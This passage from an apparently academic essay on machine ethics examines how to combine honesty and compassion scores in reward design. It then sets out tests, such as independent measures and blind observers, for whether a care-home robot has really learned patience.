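| Flattering | 3 | 8 | 11 | 24 |
| Tactful | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

No policy beats another on both scores, and the usual way to choose between them is a weighted sum. With a weight of $w$ on honesty and $1-w$ on compassion, the blunt policy scores $3 + 5w$, the flattering one $8 - 5w$ and the tactful one 5. Whatever the weight, either the blunt or the flattering policy scores at least 5.5, so no weighted sum selects the tactful one. The weights also depend on the units. If the designer measured honesty out of 100 instead of 10, the unweighted sums would be 83, 38 and 55, and the blunt policy would win. Ghasemi and Crowley observe that moral objectives usually lack a common scale.

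A rule that demands at least 5 on each score does select the tactful policy. So does multiplying the two scores, which again produces a single number. But this number ranks whole policies and can't be divided into a fixed reward for each act, because the value of one more kind act depends on how honest the agent is overall. Anyone who ranks policies consistently can give each one a number, but it doesn't follow that the agent must learn from a single reward after each act.

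Taking the minimum of the two scores still fails if each score is first averaged over many days. An agent that tossed a coin each morning to choose between bluntness and flattery would average 5.5 on both scores and beat the tactful agent, though its patients would get cruelty on some days and lies on others. To exclude it, the designer has to take the minimum for each day, or better, for each conversation.

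Several virtues don't have to be reduced to a single reward, but someone still has to choose the rule that combines them. A fixed minimum of 5 is also no substitute for using practical wisdom to judge the particular case.

The objection that virtue terms merely relabel rewards also applies to vector rewards. The components called "honesty" and "compassion" could be called "score 1" and "score 2", and each name needs its own justification.

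### What would justify the name

Suppose developers follow Stenseke's advice and build a companion robot for a care home. During training, they reward it for waiting while residents answer its questions, then announce that it has learned patience. Several findings would support the claim that they modelled a virtue rather than just renamed a reward for waiting.

- **Reach.** The robot also slows down for someone with a walking frame and repeats an explanation without cutting it short, although nobody trained it on these or connected them by hand. Generosity in BridgeWorld covers several kinds of situation, but only because Stenseke wrote the connections.
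- **An independent measure.** If the reward was for seconds waited, then seconds waited can't also be the proof of patience. The developers could ask residents whether they felt hurried. In the *Papers, Please* experiment, the target and the test were nearly the same.
- **Two ways to fail.** The robot can wait too long as well as too briefly, and the right length depends on the resident. If a man stops answering because he has fainted, a patient carer doesn't go on waiting.
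- **A cause inside the robot.** Some identifiable part of the program affects patience in all of these situations, and weakening it makes the robot hasty while leaving its speech and movement intact. A shared cause would be evidence for one trait instead of several separate habits.
- **A history of practice.** The robot became patient through its own acts of waiting, and the trait passes the persistence tests. This is what would connect the model to habituation, because a developer could also produce patience by setting a number.

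McDermott's warning suggests that the developers could also show recordings of the robot to people who don't know what it was meant to learn, and ask them to describe its character in a word. They should also show recordings of a second robot that simply pauses for eight seconds after every question. If observers call both robots patient equally often, their choice of word is no evidence that the first robot learned more than a delay.
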